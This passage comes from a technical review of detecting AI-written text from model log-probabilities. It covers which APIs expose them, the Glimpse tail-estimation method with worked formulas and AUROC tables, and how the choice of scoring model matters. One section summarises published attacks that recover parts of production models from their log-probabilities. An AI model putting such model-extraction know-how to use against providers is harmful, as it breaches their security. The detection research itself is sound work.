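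From GPT-5.1 onwards, users could set the reasoning effort to "none", and log-probabilities became partly available again. In the 2026 forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user tested four models with different settings. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per position. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned one, and requests for two or more produced a server error. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 now accepted a request for 20, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The errors look more like a fault than a policy, since OpenAI's interface has explicit refusal messages for models that do not allow log-probabilities.

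One alternative token per position is of little use to a detector. With the workaround of sending a passage one prefix at a time, the user would learn the probability of the passage's next token only if that token was the one the model ranked most likely or the one it happened to generate.

For GPT-6 models, OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requires developers to remove any request for log-probabilities unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra have that setting, which implies that they can return log-probabilities, although the guide does not say so directly. GPT-6.1 Sol does not have the setting, so it cannot return them. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, supports neither log-probabilities nor the "none" setting.

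The same may be true of GPT-5.6, which also has the setting, according to an October version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. It is unclear whether the same is true of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November.

| Model | Reasoning can be off | Log-probabilities for the reply | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | None | Users' tests, 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Up to five alternatives | Users' tests, 2026 |
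| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | One alternative, errors above that | Users' tests, 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | One alternative at first, later 20 | Users' tests, 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 | Yes | Possibly | OpenAI, 22 October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Probably | OpenAI, 25 November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | None | OpenAI, 3 September 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None | OpenAI, 25 November 2026 |

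Access can change quickly. GPT-6 Sol came out on 22 September with the "none" setting, but GPT-6.1 Sol, which lacks that setting, replaced it as the recommended model a week later. The older chat models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return log-probabilities without any special setting, but OpenAI plans to shut them down on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna in their place.

If GPT-6 Luna returns log-probabilities, the prefix-by-prefix workaround would now be cheap. At the launch prices in OpenAI's changelog, the roughly 140,000 input tokens for a 500-token essay would cost about 1.4 cents with GPT-6 Luna and 28 cents with GPT-6 Sol. A school could check 10,000 essays with GPT-6 Luna for about $140, but it would still have to make five million calls and deal with the workaround's other problems.

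The models available for scoring may also not be the ones that wrote the text. GPT-6.1 Terra is a promising candidate for a scoring model because OpenAI recommends it for drafting and revising text. But if a student used GPT-6 Astra to write an essay, no outsider could score the essay with that model. Another OpenAI model could only serve as a surrogate, as an open-weight model would, and it would give the detector less access.

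Turning reasoning off for scoring creates a mismatch even when the source and scoring models are the same. A reasoning model writes its answer after reasoning that the detector never sees, and that reasoning can make otherwise surprising words predictable. This is a version of the capybara problem in which the detector lacks the reasoning as well as the prompt.

### Other providers

Other companies' policies have varied widely. The following positions are from 2025 and predate the companies' current models, so they may have changed.

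| Provider | Log-probabilities in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | None |
| Mistral | None |
| Cohere | Output only, for the chosen tokens |
| xAI | Output only, with up to 8 alternatives |
| Google | Output only, with up to 20 alternatives, for some Gemini models |
| DeepSeek | Output only, with up to 20 alternatives, for its chat model; an error for its reasoning model |

DeepSeek made the same distinction as OpenAI between chat and reasoning models. Cohere also made a similar change to OpenAI's. Its older text-generation interface had an option to return likelihoods for both the prompt and the reply, but its newer chat interface did not have that option.

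In a December 2025 survey, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Timothée Chauvin and colleagues tested endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models at many companies. They wanted to use log-probabilities to detect when a provider silently changes a model. Of the endpoints they could reach, 23% returned log-probabilities, with 5 to 20 per position.

This figure probably makes closed models look more accessible than they are. OpenRouter offers many open-weight models, and several companies may host the same one. A detector's user can download those models and compute the full distribution without anyone's permission.

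### Why companies might withhold log-probabilities

OpenAI told developers in an email, reproduced in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, that the 2026 shutdowns were meant to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model. For babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, it also cited declining usage. None of these reasons concerns log-probabilities, so detectors may have lost their access as a side effect of the company retiring old models. That would not explain the 2023 restriction, which removed one function from a model that stayed in service for almost three more years.

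Security is a more plausible reason for such restrictions. A language model computes its tens of thousands of logits from a much shorter internal vector. This step leaves traces in the outputs, and in March 2024 two research groups showed that outsiders could use log-probabilities to learn about it.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also found the length of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal vector and estimated that recovering the model's final layer would cost under $2,000. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Matthew Finlayson, Xiang Ren and Swabha Swayamdipta put the length of that vector at about 4,096.

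Neither group could copy a whole model, because the final layer is only a small part of one. But companies treat even a model's dimensions as secret, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack by Carlini and colleagues harder, without removing log-probabilities altogether. Finlayson and colleagues noted that users could also benefit from the leak by checking whether a provider had changed its model without telling them.

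Providers may have other motives for withholding log-probabilities. Log-probabilities make it easier to train an imitation of a model, and input log-probabilities let outsiders test whether a text was in the training data, though the test is weak for most prose. Returning input log-probabilities can also interfere with caching. A provider that has stored its work on a prompt normally skips those positions the next time, but would have to recompute their probabilities if the user asked for them.

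Developers have guessed at OpenAI's reasons. After the 2023 restriction, one suggested that OpenAI wanted to stop people from running student assignments through its models to get a detection score. Others thought log-probabilities revealed too much about copyrighted training text, or made changes to a model too easy to notice. For reasoning models, a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* guessed that OpenAI had been computing a separate, altered set of probabilities for the public, to hide special tokens and mask tokens outside the top 20, and had then stopped. If so, the log-probabilities OpenAI released would not always have been the model's own.

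The security risk is a good reason to limit detailed log-probabilities, but a weaker reason to withhold a single rounded curvature score, which would disclose much less per query. For now, anyone scoring text with a closed model has to work with a short list of probabilities at each position, if the company provides one, and estimate the rest.

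## Estimating the probabilities that are withheld

Glimpse estimates a model's full probability distribution from a short list of its probabilities, so that white-box detectors can use a closed model for scoring. Bao and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. They tested it on OpenAI models that returned input log-probabilities, which no current OpenAI model appears to do. The results are still a useful measure of how much a detector loses when it sees only the top few probabilities, and how much a simple estimate can recover.

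### What Glimpse keeps and what it fills in

At each position in a passage, Glimpse needs two things from the scoring model: the exact probability of the token that actually comes next, and the $K$ largest probabilities on the list. $K$ is five by default and can be as low as one. Glimpse leaves these numbers as they are and estimates only the tail, which has to hold whatever probability is left over:

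$$p_{\text{rest}}=1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the token ranked $k$. Bao and colleagues keep the known top $K$ probabilities and require only that all the probabilities add up to one and fall as the rank increases. They avoided the usual method, which is to fit one curve to the top $K$ values and read every probability off it, because the curve would replace the known probabilities with slightly wrong ones.

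Many tails satisfy these conditions, so Glimpse must also assume a shape for the tail. It stops the list at rank $M$, which is 100 or 1,000 depending on the estimator. The list is far shorter than a vocabulary, but very small probabilities have almost no effect on the scores.

The completed list has no token names below the top $K$. One-model curvature and entropy depend only on the probabilities, so Glimpse can compute them by summing over ranks instead of tokens. For rank, Glimpse has the exact probability of the passage's own token, so it estimates the token's rank by finding the closest probability in the completed list and using that entry's rank.

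The exact probability of the passage's own token is the only number Glimpse cannot estimate. If the passage continues after "President" with a word outside the top three, the completed list might have tail entries of 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and so on, but it doesn't show which entry belongs to that word. Glimpse can therefore supply $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but not the passage's log-probability. An untested shortcut would be to give every unlisted token the tail's average log-probability, but this would treat a slightly unusual synonym the same as a bizarre word.

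This is why Glimpse doesn't work with an interface that returns only output log-probabilities. With OpenAI's old echo option, Bao and colleagues scored three test sets in 462 seconds.

### Three shapes for the tail

The simplest of the three estimators uses a geometric tail, in which each probability is a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the one before:

$$p(k)=p_K\,\lambda^{k-K}\quad\text{for }k>K$$

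If the list were endless, these terms would add up to $p_K\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. Setting this equal to $p_{\text{rest}}$ and solving gives

$$\lambda\approx\frac{p_{\text{rest}}}{p_K+p_{\text{rest}}}$$

With $K=1$, this is the textbook geometric distribution, in which $\lambda=1-p_1$. The actual list stops at rank $M$, so the exact condition has an extra term:

$$p_K\,\frac{\lambda-\lambda^{M-K+1}}{1-\lambda}=p_{\text{rest}}$$

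When $\lambda^{M-K+1}$ is close to zero, the simple formula is good enough. Otherwise, Glimpse starts from the simple answer $\lambda_0$ and corrects it repeatedly until it settles:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=1-\frac{(\lambda_t-\lambda_t^{M-K+1})\,p_K}{p_{\text{rest}}}$$

The correction is rarely needed with a list of 1,000. If the tail holds ten times as much probability as the last known token, $\lambda$ is 0.91 and the extra term is negligible. The term matters only if the tail holds several hundred times as much, which happens only when almost any token could come next.

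The second estimator is based on Zipf's law, which says that the frequency of a word in a language falls roughly in inverse proportion to its rank. Bao and colleagues assume that something similar is true of the possible next tokens in a particular context:

$$p(k)=p_K\left(\frac{\beta}{k-K+\beta}\right)^{\alpha}\quad\text{for }k>K$$

Typical values for English as a whole are $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2.7$. This tail falls quickly at first and then much more slowly than a geometric one. It has two unknowns, and many pairs of values would give the right total. Glimpse picks the pair that minimises a loss:

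$$\left(\sum_{k=1}^{M-K}\Big(\frac{\beta}{k+\beta}\Big)^{\alpha}-\frac{p_{\text{rest}}}{p_K}\right)^2+(\alpha-1)^2+0.001\,(\beta-2.7)^2$$

The first term is large when the tail's total probability is wrong, and the other two keep $\alpha$ and $\beta$ near their typical values. The last term has a small weight, so $\beta$ can move a long way without adding much to the loss, while $\alpha$ stays close to 1. To save time, Glimpse computes the sum in advance for 10,000 pairs of values and searches the table. Because the total is only one part of the loss, the completed list can add up to slightly more or less than one.

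The third estimator, a small neural network with one hidden layer, learns the tail's shape from examples. It takes the logarithms of the top $K$ probabilities and outputs $M-K$ shares that add up to one. Multiplying these shares by $p_{\text{rest}}$ gives the tail. Bao and colleagues trained the network on the full distributions of an open model such as the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Its probabilities generally fall with rank because those in its training examples did, though nothing forces them to.

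This estimator does not assume a mathematical form for the tail, but it does assume that a closed model's tails resemble those of a small open model with similar top probabilities. That is uncertain, because when Bao and colleagues averaged the top five probabilities over news articles, larger models gave the first token more probability, and the probabilities after it fell more steeply.

### One position worked by hand

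The top three probabilities after "President", 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11, leave 0.28 for the tail. The decay factor for a geometric tail is

$$\lambda=\frac{0.28}{0.11+0.28}=0.718$$

The fourth token therefore gets $0.11\times0.718=0.079$, the fifth 0.057 and the sixth 0.041. The first ten tokens in the tail account for 96% of the tail's total probability.

The three known tokens contribute −0.95 to the expected log-probability:

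$$0.37\log0.37+0.24\log0.24+0.11\log0.11=-0.368-0.343-0.243=-0.953$$

The geometric tail contributes another −0.947, for a total of −1.90. The standard deviation is 1.12. The passage's actual next token, "Joe", has a log-probability of −0.99, so its score is

$$\frac{-0.99-(-1.90)}{1.12}=0.81$$

If the detector instead sets the tail to zero, the expected log-probability is only −0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.69. "Joe" then scores −0.06, which makes the model's most likely token look slightly less probable than expected. Rescaling the three known probabilities to add up to one wouldn't fix this, because the score would then be almost zero.

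The table also includes the Zipfian tail, for which the loss is smallest at $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.4$, and the flat tail from the earlier example, which has 28 tokens at 0.01 each. The last column gives the score if the passage had continued with a token of probability 0.01.

| Tail | Expected log-probability | Standard deviation | Score of "Joe" | Score of a token at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
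| None | −0.95 | 0.69 | −0.06 | −5.26 |
| Geometric | −1.90 | 1.12 | 0.81 | −2.41 |
| Flat | −2.24 | 1.52 | 0.82 | −1.56 |
| Zipfian | −2.44 | 1.90 | 0.76 | −1.14 |

The three tails have very different expected values, but "Joe" gets nearly the same score with each of them. A tail that reaches further down lowers the expected log-probability and raises the standard deviation, and the two changes largely cancel. The tail's shape matters more for surprising tokens, whose scores range from −1.14 to −2.41.

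### Comparing the estimates with true distributions

Bao and colleagues checked the estimates on GPT-Neo, whose full distribution anyone can compute. They hid all but the top $K$ probabilities, filled in the tail with each estimator and measured how far the result was from the truth. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

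$$D=\sum_k p(k)\log\frac{p(k)}{\tilde p(k)}$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution and $\tilde p$ is the estimate. The top $K$ probabilities are the same in both, so the logarithms of their ratios are zero and only the tail contributes. If the estimated tail also has the right total, $D$ equals $p_{\text{rest}}$ multiplied by the divergence between the two tails after each is rescaled to sum to 1. We therefore expect $D$ to shrink as $K$ grows, because less probability is left to estimate, and Bao and colleagues found that it does.

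The neural network's estimates were closest to the true distributions overall, and the geometric tail's were furthest away. Bao and colleagues give GPT-Neo as an example of a model to train the network on. If they used it, the network had an advantage because it was tested on the same model. Its lead might be smaller on a model from another family.

They then used GPT-Neo to detect news articles by GPT-4, once with its true distributions and once with the estimates. Detection with the estimates was not much worse than with the true distributions for curvature and log-rank, and clearly better for rank.

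A likely reason for the improvement in rank is that the estimate limits the influence of rare tokens, which can otherwise dominate a passage's average. With Glimpse, no rank can exceed $M$, and most are much lower. For a geometric tail, the estimated rank of a token with probability $p$ is roughly

$$K+\frac{\log(p/p_K)}{\log\lambda}$$

In the "President" example, a token with a probability of one in 100,000 gets a rank of 31, although its true rank could be in the thousands. The estimated rank rises with the token's negative log-probability, so the "rank" score is closer to log-probability, which is a better detector than rank.

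Wong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *kNNProxy*, found a similar benefit from limiting extreme values in a detector with an open scoring model. When they raised all token log-probabilities below −7.5 to that value, the AUROC increased from 0.911 to 0.943. A stricter limit of −5 eliminated most of the gain.

### The cost of leaving out the tail

The most direct test of the estimate's value used GPT-3.5 as the scoring model. Bao and colleagues compared the geometric tail with what they call the naive approach, which sets every probability below the top five to zero. They used news articles, stories and answers to medical questions by five commercial models (ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro), for 15 combinations of subject and source model. Curvature had an average AUROC of 0.9630 with the geometric tail and 0.9311 without it.

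This difference nearly doubles the shortfall from a perfect score, from 0.037 to 0.069. GPT-3.5's average log-probability, which needs no information about other tokens, had a mean AUROC of 0.902 in the same 15 tests. The top five probabilities alone therefore provide about half of the improvement from average log-probability to estimated curvature, and filling in the tail provides the other half.

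Leaving out the tail causes a larger error at some positions than at others. After "President", it changes the expected log-probability by 0.95. Suppose that at another position the top three probabilities are 0.97, 0.01 and 0.005. The expected log-probability is −0.20 with a geometric tail and −0.10 without one, an error of 0.10. An error of the same size everywhere would lower the scores of human and machine passages of equal length by similar amounts, and would change their ranking less. Because the error is instead largest where the text is least predictable, it undoes part of the correction that curvature was designed to make, and a machine-written story on an odd subject again looks more human than it should.

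Using a tail matters much more than which of the three the detector uses. The table gives average AUROCs for the five source models. The pooled tests mix the three kinds of text, so scores also have to be comparable across all three.

| Score | GPT-3.5 scoring, 15 separate tests | GPT-3.5 scoring, pooled | GPT-4 scoring, 15 separate tests | GPT-4 scoring, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature, geometric tail | 0.963 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.955 |
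| Curvature, Zipfian tail | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Curvature, neural network | 0.963 | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| Curvature, no tail | 0.931 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Average log-probability | 0.902 | 0.873 | not reported | not reported |

The geometric tail did best on stories and medical answers, and the Zipfian tail did best on news. Bao and colleagues suggest that different estimators may suit different situations, but with GPT-3.5 the gaps between the best and worst estimator for each kind of text were 0.005 or less. Each test used 150 human passages and 150 machine passages, so an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.01. Some of that error cancels because all three estimators scored the same passages, but such small gaps are still weak evidence for choosing between them. The pooled result for GPT-3.5, where the geometric tail was ahead by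 0.006 to 0.010, is somewhat better evidence for it, although the order was reversed with GPT-4.

Glimpse was much less useful for the other scores. In the pooled tests with GPT-3.5, estimated log-rank averaged an AUROC of 0.868 and estimated rank 0.809. Neither beat the average log-probability, at 0.873, which the interface already provided exactly. Estimated entropy scored 0.306, so machine text usually had lower entropy, as it did with open scoring models. Among the scores Bao and colleagues tried, only curvature justified estimating the tail. With curvature, GPT-3.5 also did better than the usual small open models, which averaged 0.906.

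### Why a less accurate tail can detect as well

The geometric tail was the furthest from GPT-Neo's true distributions, yet Bao and colleagues found that it detected machine text as well as the other estimators or better. Within each estimator, curvature and log-rank did worse as the divergence from the true distributions increased, but this pattern did not hold across estimators. Bao and colleagues conclude that something besides similarity to the true distribution affects detection, but they don't say what.

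The formulas suggest that this happens because divergence, unlike curvature, is very sensitive to how small the estimated probabilities are in the far tail. Imagine 100 unlikely tokens, each with a true probability of 0.0001, which together hold 1% of the total. If an estimator gives each of them a probability of $10^{-10}$, they add 0.14 to the divergence. If it gives them $10^{-20}$, they add 0.37. In both cases, their estimated contribution to $\mu$ is practically zero, when it should be −0.09. A geometric tail is likely to inflate the divergence in this way because its probabilities shrink by a constant factor at every step and soon become far too small.

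Curvature also uses only two numbers from each distribution, the mean and the variance of the log-probability, so very different lists can produce similar scores, as the three tails did for "Joe". AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an error that shifts the scores of human and machine passages equally does not affect it.

Once the tail holds the right amount of probability in a plausible shape, making it more realistic may bring little further benefit. Confirming this would require measuring the errors in $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately for human and machine text, but Bao and colleagues report only the overall divergence.

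### How many probabilities the estimate needs

With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as scoring models, detection with the geometric tail generally improved as $K$ increased. The other two estimators were less consistent. Setting $K$ to 1 gave the best results for log-rank with the Zipfian tail, and for both curvature and log-rank with the neural network and GPT-4. Glimpse can therefore work with a single probability at each position.

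In the example, if the interface returned only the probability of "Joe", 0.37, a geometric tail would have $\lambda=0.63$ and give the next two tokens probabilities of 0.23 and 0.15. Their true values are 0.24 and 0.11. The expected log-probability would be −1.78, compared with −1.90 when three probabilities are known, and "Joe" would score 0.79 instead of 0.81. The top probability indicates how open the choice was, which is most of the information needed for the correction.

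An interface that returned input log-probabilities with one alternative per position would thus be a good basis for curvature.

The effect of the list's length, $M$, also depended on the estimator. For GPT-4's writing, a longer list steadily improved detection with the geometric tail. With the Zipfian tail, it improved detection by log-rank but worsened detection by curvature, and a limited test suggested that the neural network followed the same pattern. This is why Bao and colleagues use 1,000 ranks for the geometric tail and 100 for the Zipfian tail and the neural network.

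Making the list longer matters more for the Zipfian tail than for the geometric one. In the "President" example, less than a millionth of the geometric tail lies beyond rank 50, so a longer list changes almost nothing. It can help only at more open positions, where the geometric tail decays slowly. Almost a fifth of the Zipfian tail lies beyond rank 50, so the choice of $M$ affects the Zipfian estimate even at ordinary positions.

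A list can also be too short to hold all the probability in the tail. Each token in the tail must be less likely than the last known one, so if five values in a list of 100 are known, the other 95 can total at most $95p_K$. If the fifth token has a probability of 0.005, that limit is 0.475, and the estimator has no valid solution if the tail holds 0.6. Such positions are probably rare, but they would be most common in unpredictable writing.

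### Checking the estimate on a closed model

The comparison with true distributions used only GPT-Neo, a small base model from 2021. Chat models have much narrower distributions, and the largest commercial models may have tails of a different shape. There is some indirect evidence that the estimate works for these models, since adding a tail improved detection with GPT-3.5 and three different estimators led to similar results. But the tails may still have been inaccurate, because all three estimators could be wrong in the same way without changing the order of the scores much.

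Nobody outside the company can repeat the direct comparison on a current closed model. When the echo option still worked, an outsider could in principle have reconstructed the full distribution at a few positions by trying every possible next token. Bao and colleagues do not report doing this.

An indirect test would be much cheaper, and it needs only output log-probabilities. When a model samples from its full distribution, the average log-probability of the tokens it picks equals the average of the true $\mu_j$, apart from random variation. An outsider could have a model write a lot of text at a temperature of 1, with no top-k or nucleus cut-off, and collect the log-probabilities of each token and its top alternatives. They would then estimate $\mu_j$ at each position from the alternatives. If the estimated tail is right on average, the average of these estimates should match the average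 log-probability of the sampled tokens. The squared differences between the tokens' log-probabilities and $\mu_j$ would provide a similar test of $\sigma_j^2$.

For example, if the generated tokens have an average log-probability of −1.2 but the geometric tail gives an average $\mu_j$ of −1.0, the estimate is too high by 0.2 per token, so the detector will score passages lower than it should.

This test follows from the definition of $\mu$, but Bao and colleagues did not run it. It would work with any model that returns output log-probabilities, which may include GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol with reasoning turned off. It could detect only errors that remain after averaging. It would also check the tails in the model's own writing, which may differ from those in human text. It assumes that the company returns the model's real log-probabilities, calculated at the same temperature.

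### Later tests of Glimpse

Three later papers include Glimpse in their comparisons, but they test the whole detector and don't examine the estimated tail separately.

Wong and colleagues used davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, with the geometric tail. They report an average AUROC of 0.930 for eight source models, compared with 0.893 for Fast-DetectGPT with its usual open models. The results for the first five source models match those in the Glimpse paper to three decimal places, so only the other three results are new evidence. Glimpse had an AUROC of 0.987 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.924 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.845 for GPT-4 Turbo. Wong and colleagues could not test GPT-4 as the scoring model for these three because OpenAI's interface no longer returned the probabilities that Glimpse needed.

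*Modeling the Attack* (Teja, Yadagiri et al., 2025) tested detectors on news articles written by 13 models, most of them open. Glimpse had an AUROC of 0.965 and caught 79% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate, slightly less than Fast-DetectGPT's 0.972 and 81%. The paper doesn't name the scoring model or the estimator, so the small difference could be due to either.

*Decoupling Content and Expression* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as Glimpse, tested how detectors handle different kinds of AI assistance. Glimpse used GPT-3.5 to score English essays, paper introductions, stories and news. On text written entirely by AI, its AUROC was 0.849, well below the 0.95 it had reached with GPT-3.5 in the original pooled tests. The new texts came from six models with varied sampling settings, including penalties for repeating words. These penalties push a model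 away from its most probable tokens, and the study found that stronger frequency penalties made the text more like human writing. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, both using the open Falcon models, did slightly better on the same texts, at 0.862 and 0.870.

Wong and colleagues also object that Glimpse has to call a company's interface for every text it checks, and that the company can change the model behind that interface without notice. Their method avoids both problems by scoring text with an open model and adjusting that model's probabilities with stored examples of machine text. The open model provides full distributions, so the method doesn't need to estimate a tail, but that model probably didn't write the passage.

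## Scoring text with a model that did not write it

Mitchell and colleagues tested how using different source and scoring models affects DetectGPT. They used three open models, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, as both source and scoring models, and tested all nine pairings. For each pairing, they averaged the results for news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories.

DetectGPT worked best when a model scored its own text. Among the scoring models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo had higher overall averages than GPT-J, even though GPT-J was the largest of the three, with six billion parameters. Someone who doesn't know the source model will therefore lose some accuracy, but can limit the loss by choosing a good scoring model. Later studies disagree about whether a small model or the most capable one available is the better choice.

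### The cost of a mismatch

*On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Fast-DetectGPT on text from 11 open models. Its average AUROC was 0.98 when each model scored its own text and 0.85 when GPT-J scored all the text. One of the three text collections differed between the two tests, so the change of scoring model may not account for the whole drop.

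The loss can be much larger with newer models. In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) used five open-weight assistants from 2025 and 2026 as source models. They gave each one an instruction, such as to continue an article or answer a question, and hid the instruction from the detectors. The scoring model was the small Qwen3.5 2B, in its base and tuned versions. For four of the assistants, they repeated the tests with the source model as the scoring model, adding its base version for detectors that need two models. The table gives AUROCs averaged over seven collections of text.

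| Source model | Log-probability, Qwen3.5 2B scoring | Log-probability, source scoring | Fast-DetectGPT, Qwen3.5 2B scoring | Fast-DetectGPT, source scoring | Binoculars, Qwen3.5 2B scoring | Binoculars, source scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.693 | 0.901 | 0.420 | 0.934 | 0.436 | 0.947 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.794 | 0.870 | 0.515 | 0.913 | 0.521 | 0.924 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.803 | 0.776 | 0.693 | 0.466 | 0.699 | 0.949 |
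| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.723 | 0.803 | 0.601 | 0.729 | 0.618 | 0.779 |
| Average | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.557 | 0.760 | 0.569 | 0.900 |

Binoculars was the best of the three detectors when it could use the source model, but it was barely better than guessing when a different model scored the text. The average log-probability, a much simpler score, lost only 0.085. Sharing a family with the source model didn't help Qwen3.5 2B, which did worse on text from Qwen3.5 35B than on text from Gemma 4.

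Detection can fail even when the scoring model wrote the text. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.466 when Gemma 4 31B scored its own text, which is worse than guessing and worse than when the mismatched Qwen model did the scoring.

### Evidence for small scoring models

*Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) ran a much larger version of the nine-pairing test, with 23 scoring models and 15 source models. The scoring models had between 70 million and 6.7 billion parameters and were used to compute DetectGPT's score. Each source model continued the first 20 tokens of each of 300 human passages from Wikipedia and a collection of stories.

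The best fully trained scoring model was OPT-125M, with an average AUROC of 0.92, about 0.07 below what the source models achieved on their own text. OPT-6.7B, the largest model tested from the same family, averaged 0.46. On ChatGPT's text, OPT-125M reached 0.81 and OPT-6.7B reached 0.58.

More training also made a scoring model worse at detection. Among copies of the Pythia models saved at several stages of training, the final copy was consistently the worst. Some partly trained copies of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model came within 0.05 of the source models' results.

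Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that a large or thoroughly trained model fits human writing more closely, so it gives human passages higher probabilities. It also tends to give low probabilities to text from smaller models. In their tests, scoring models were generally able to detect text from models of their own size or larger, so the smallest scoring models worked for the widest range of sources.

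This explains why OPT-6.7B failed on text from small models, but not why it reached only 0.67 on text from GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The finding also comes from DetectGPT, which performs poorly when the scoring model is not the one that wrote the text. In the tests for *Glimpse*, with GPT-Neo scoring text from five commercial models, DetectGPT averaged 0.742, while the plain average log-probability reached 0.837. A scoring model that works poorly for DetectGPT could still work well for curvature.

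### Evidence for large commercial scoring models

Bao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Glimpse*, that larger models can be better general-purpose scoring models. Across their five source models, all from 2023 and 2024, curvature averaged 0.954 with GPT-3.5 as the scoring model and 0.906 with the open pair of GPT-Neo and GPT-J, so using GPT-3.5 cut the distance to a perfect score by about half.

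The full results don't show a simple advantage for size. The table gives the pooled results, with a geometric tail for the four OpenAI models.

| Scoring model | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, with GPT-J | 0.949 | 0.900 | 0.926 | 0.947 | 0.807 | 0.906 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 0.763 | 0.574 | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.616 | 0.679 |
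| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.766 | 0.686 | 0.781 | 0.812 | 0.684 | 0.746 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.780 | 0.727 | 0.821 | 0.851 | 0.755 | 0.787 |
| Babbage | 0.976 | 0.897 | 0.944 | 0.970 | 0.808 | 0.919 |
| Davinci | 0.976 | 0.913 | 0.961 | 0.974 | 0.860 | 0.937 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.977 | 0.941 | 0.958 | 0.969 | 0.924 | 0.954 |
| GPT-4 | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.962 | 0.982 | 0.895 | 0.955 |

Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 are larger and several years newer than GPT-Neo, but both did much worse. Babbage, which has 1.3 billion parameters according to Bao and colleagues, did better than GPT-Neo at half its size. They write that Babbage did better for all five source models, but it was very slightly behind for GPT-4.

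Scoring text with the model that wrote it improved detection only in some cases. GPT-4 detected its own text better than any other scoring model did. GPT-3.5, the model behind the version of ChatGPT tested, detected ChatGPT's text no better than Babbage did. Across all source models, over 90% of GPT-3.5's lead over Babbage came from text written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The large models had a clearer advantage when Bao and colleagues chose one threshold on ChatGPT's text and used it for all five source models. GPT-3.5 classified 90% of passages correctly and GPT-4 89%, compared with 82% for both Babbage and the GPT-Neo pair. Babbage ranked passages from each source model well, but its best threshold for one source model did not suit the others. Someone checking text of unknown origin needs a single threshold, so this gap in accuracy is a stronger argument for GPT-3.5 than the difference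 in AUROC.

### Why newer open models did worse

GPT-Neo had one advantage in this comparison, as it was the only scoring model with a separate sampling model. A second model adds little when models score their own text, but it could matter more when a different model wrote the text. This advantage probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-Neo's average log-probability, which needs no second model, reached 0.837, still higher than the curvature results for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Babbage also reached 0.919 without a second model.

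The base models Babbage and Davinci and the tuned assistants GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all did well, so chat tuning doesn't distinguish good scoring models from bad ones. Davinci and GPT-3.5 are the closest comparison, since Bao and colleagues list both at 175 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 was ahead by only 0.017, mostly because it did better on Gemini's text. The two models may differ in many ways besides tuning.

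Alternatively, the newer models may have seen the human test passages during training, which would make those passages look machine-written. All three collections date from 2018 or 2019, before any of these scoring models, and later models generally train on more web text. The results for the Pythia copies are consistent with this explanation, since more training made the same model worse at detection. Results in other languages are also consistent with it. Llama 3 beat the GPT-Neo pair on ChatGPT's text in four of six languages other than English, and the two were close when the languages were pooled, at 0.871 and 0.886. But OpenAI's models had probably seen the English passages too, and they did well. Testing all the scoring models on human texts written after their training would help settle this.

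The dispute also remains unsettled for newer source models. Wang and colleagues had nine open models score text from OLMo 3.1 32B. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC ranged from 0.230 with Gemma 4 31B to 0.825 with Falcon 7B, a 2023 model from the original Binoculars pair. The newer Falcon3 7B reached only 0.653. Larger models in the same family did no better. Qwen3.5 went from 0.515 at 2 billion parameters to 0.513 at 9 billion and 0.456 at 35 billion, and Gemma 4 fell from 0.507 at 12 billion to 0.230 at 31 billion. A user could exploit a reversed signal like Gemma's only by knowing about the reversal in advance.

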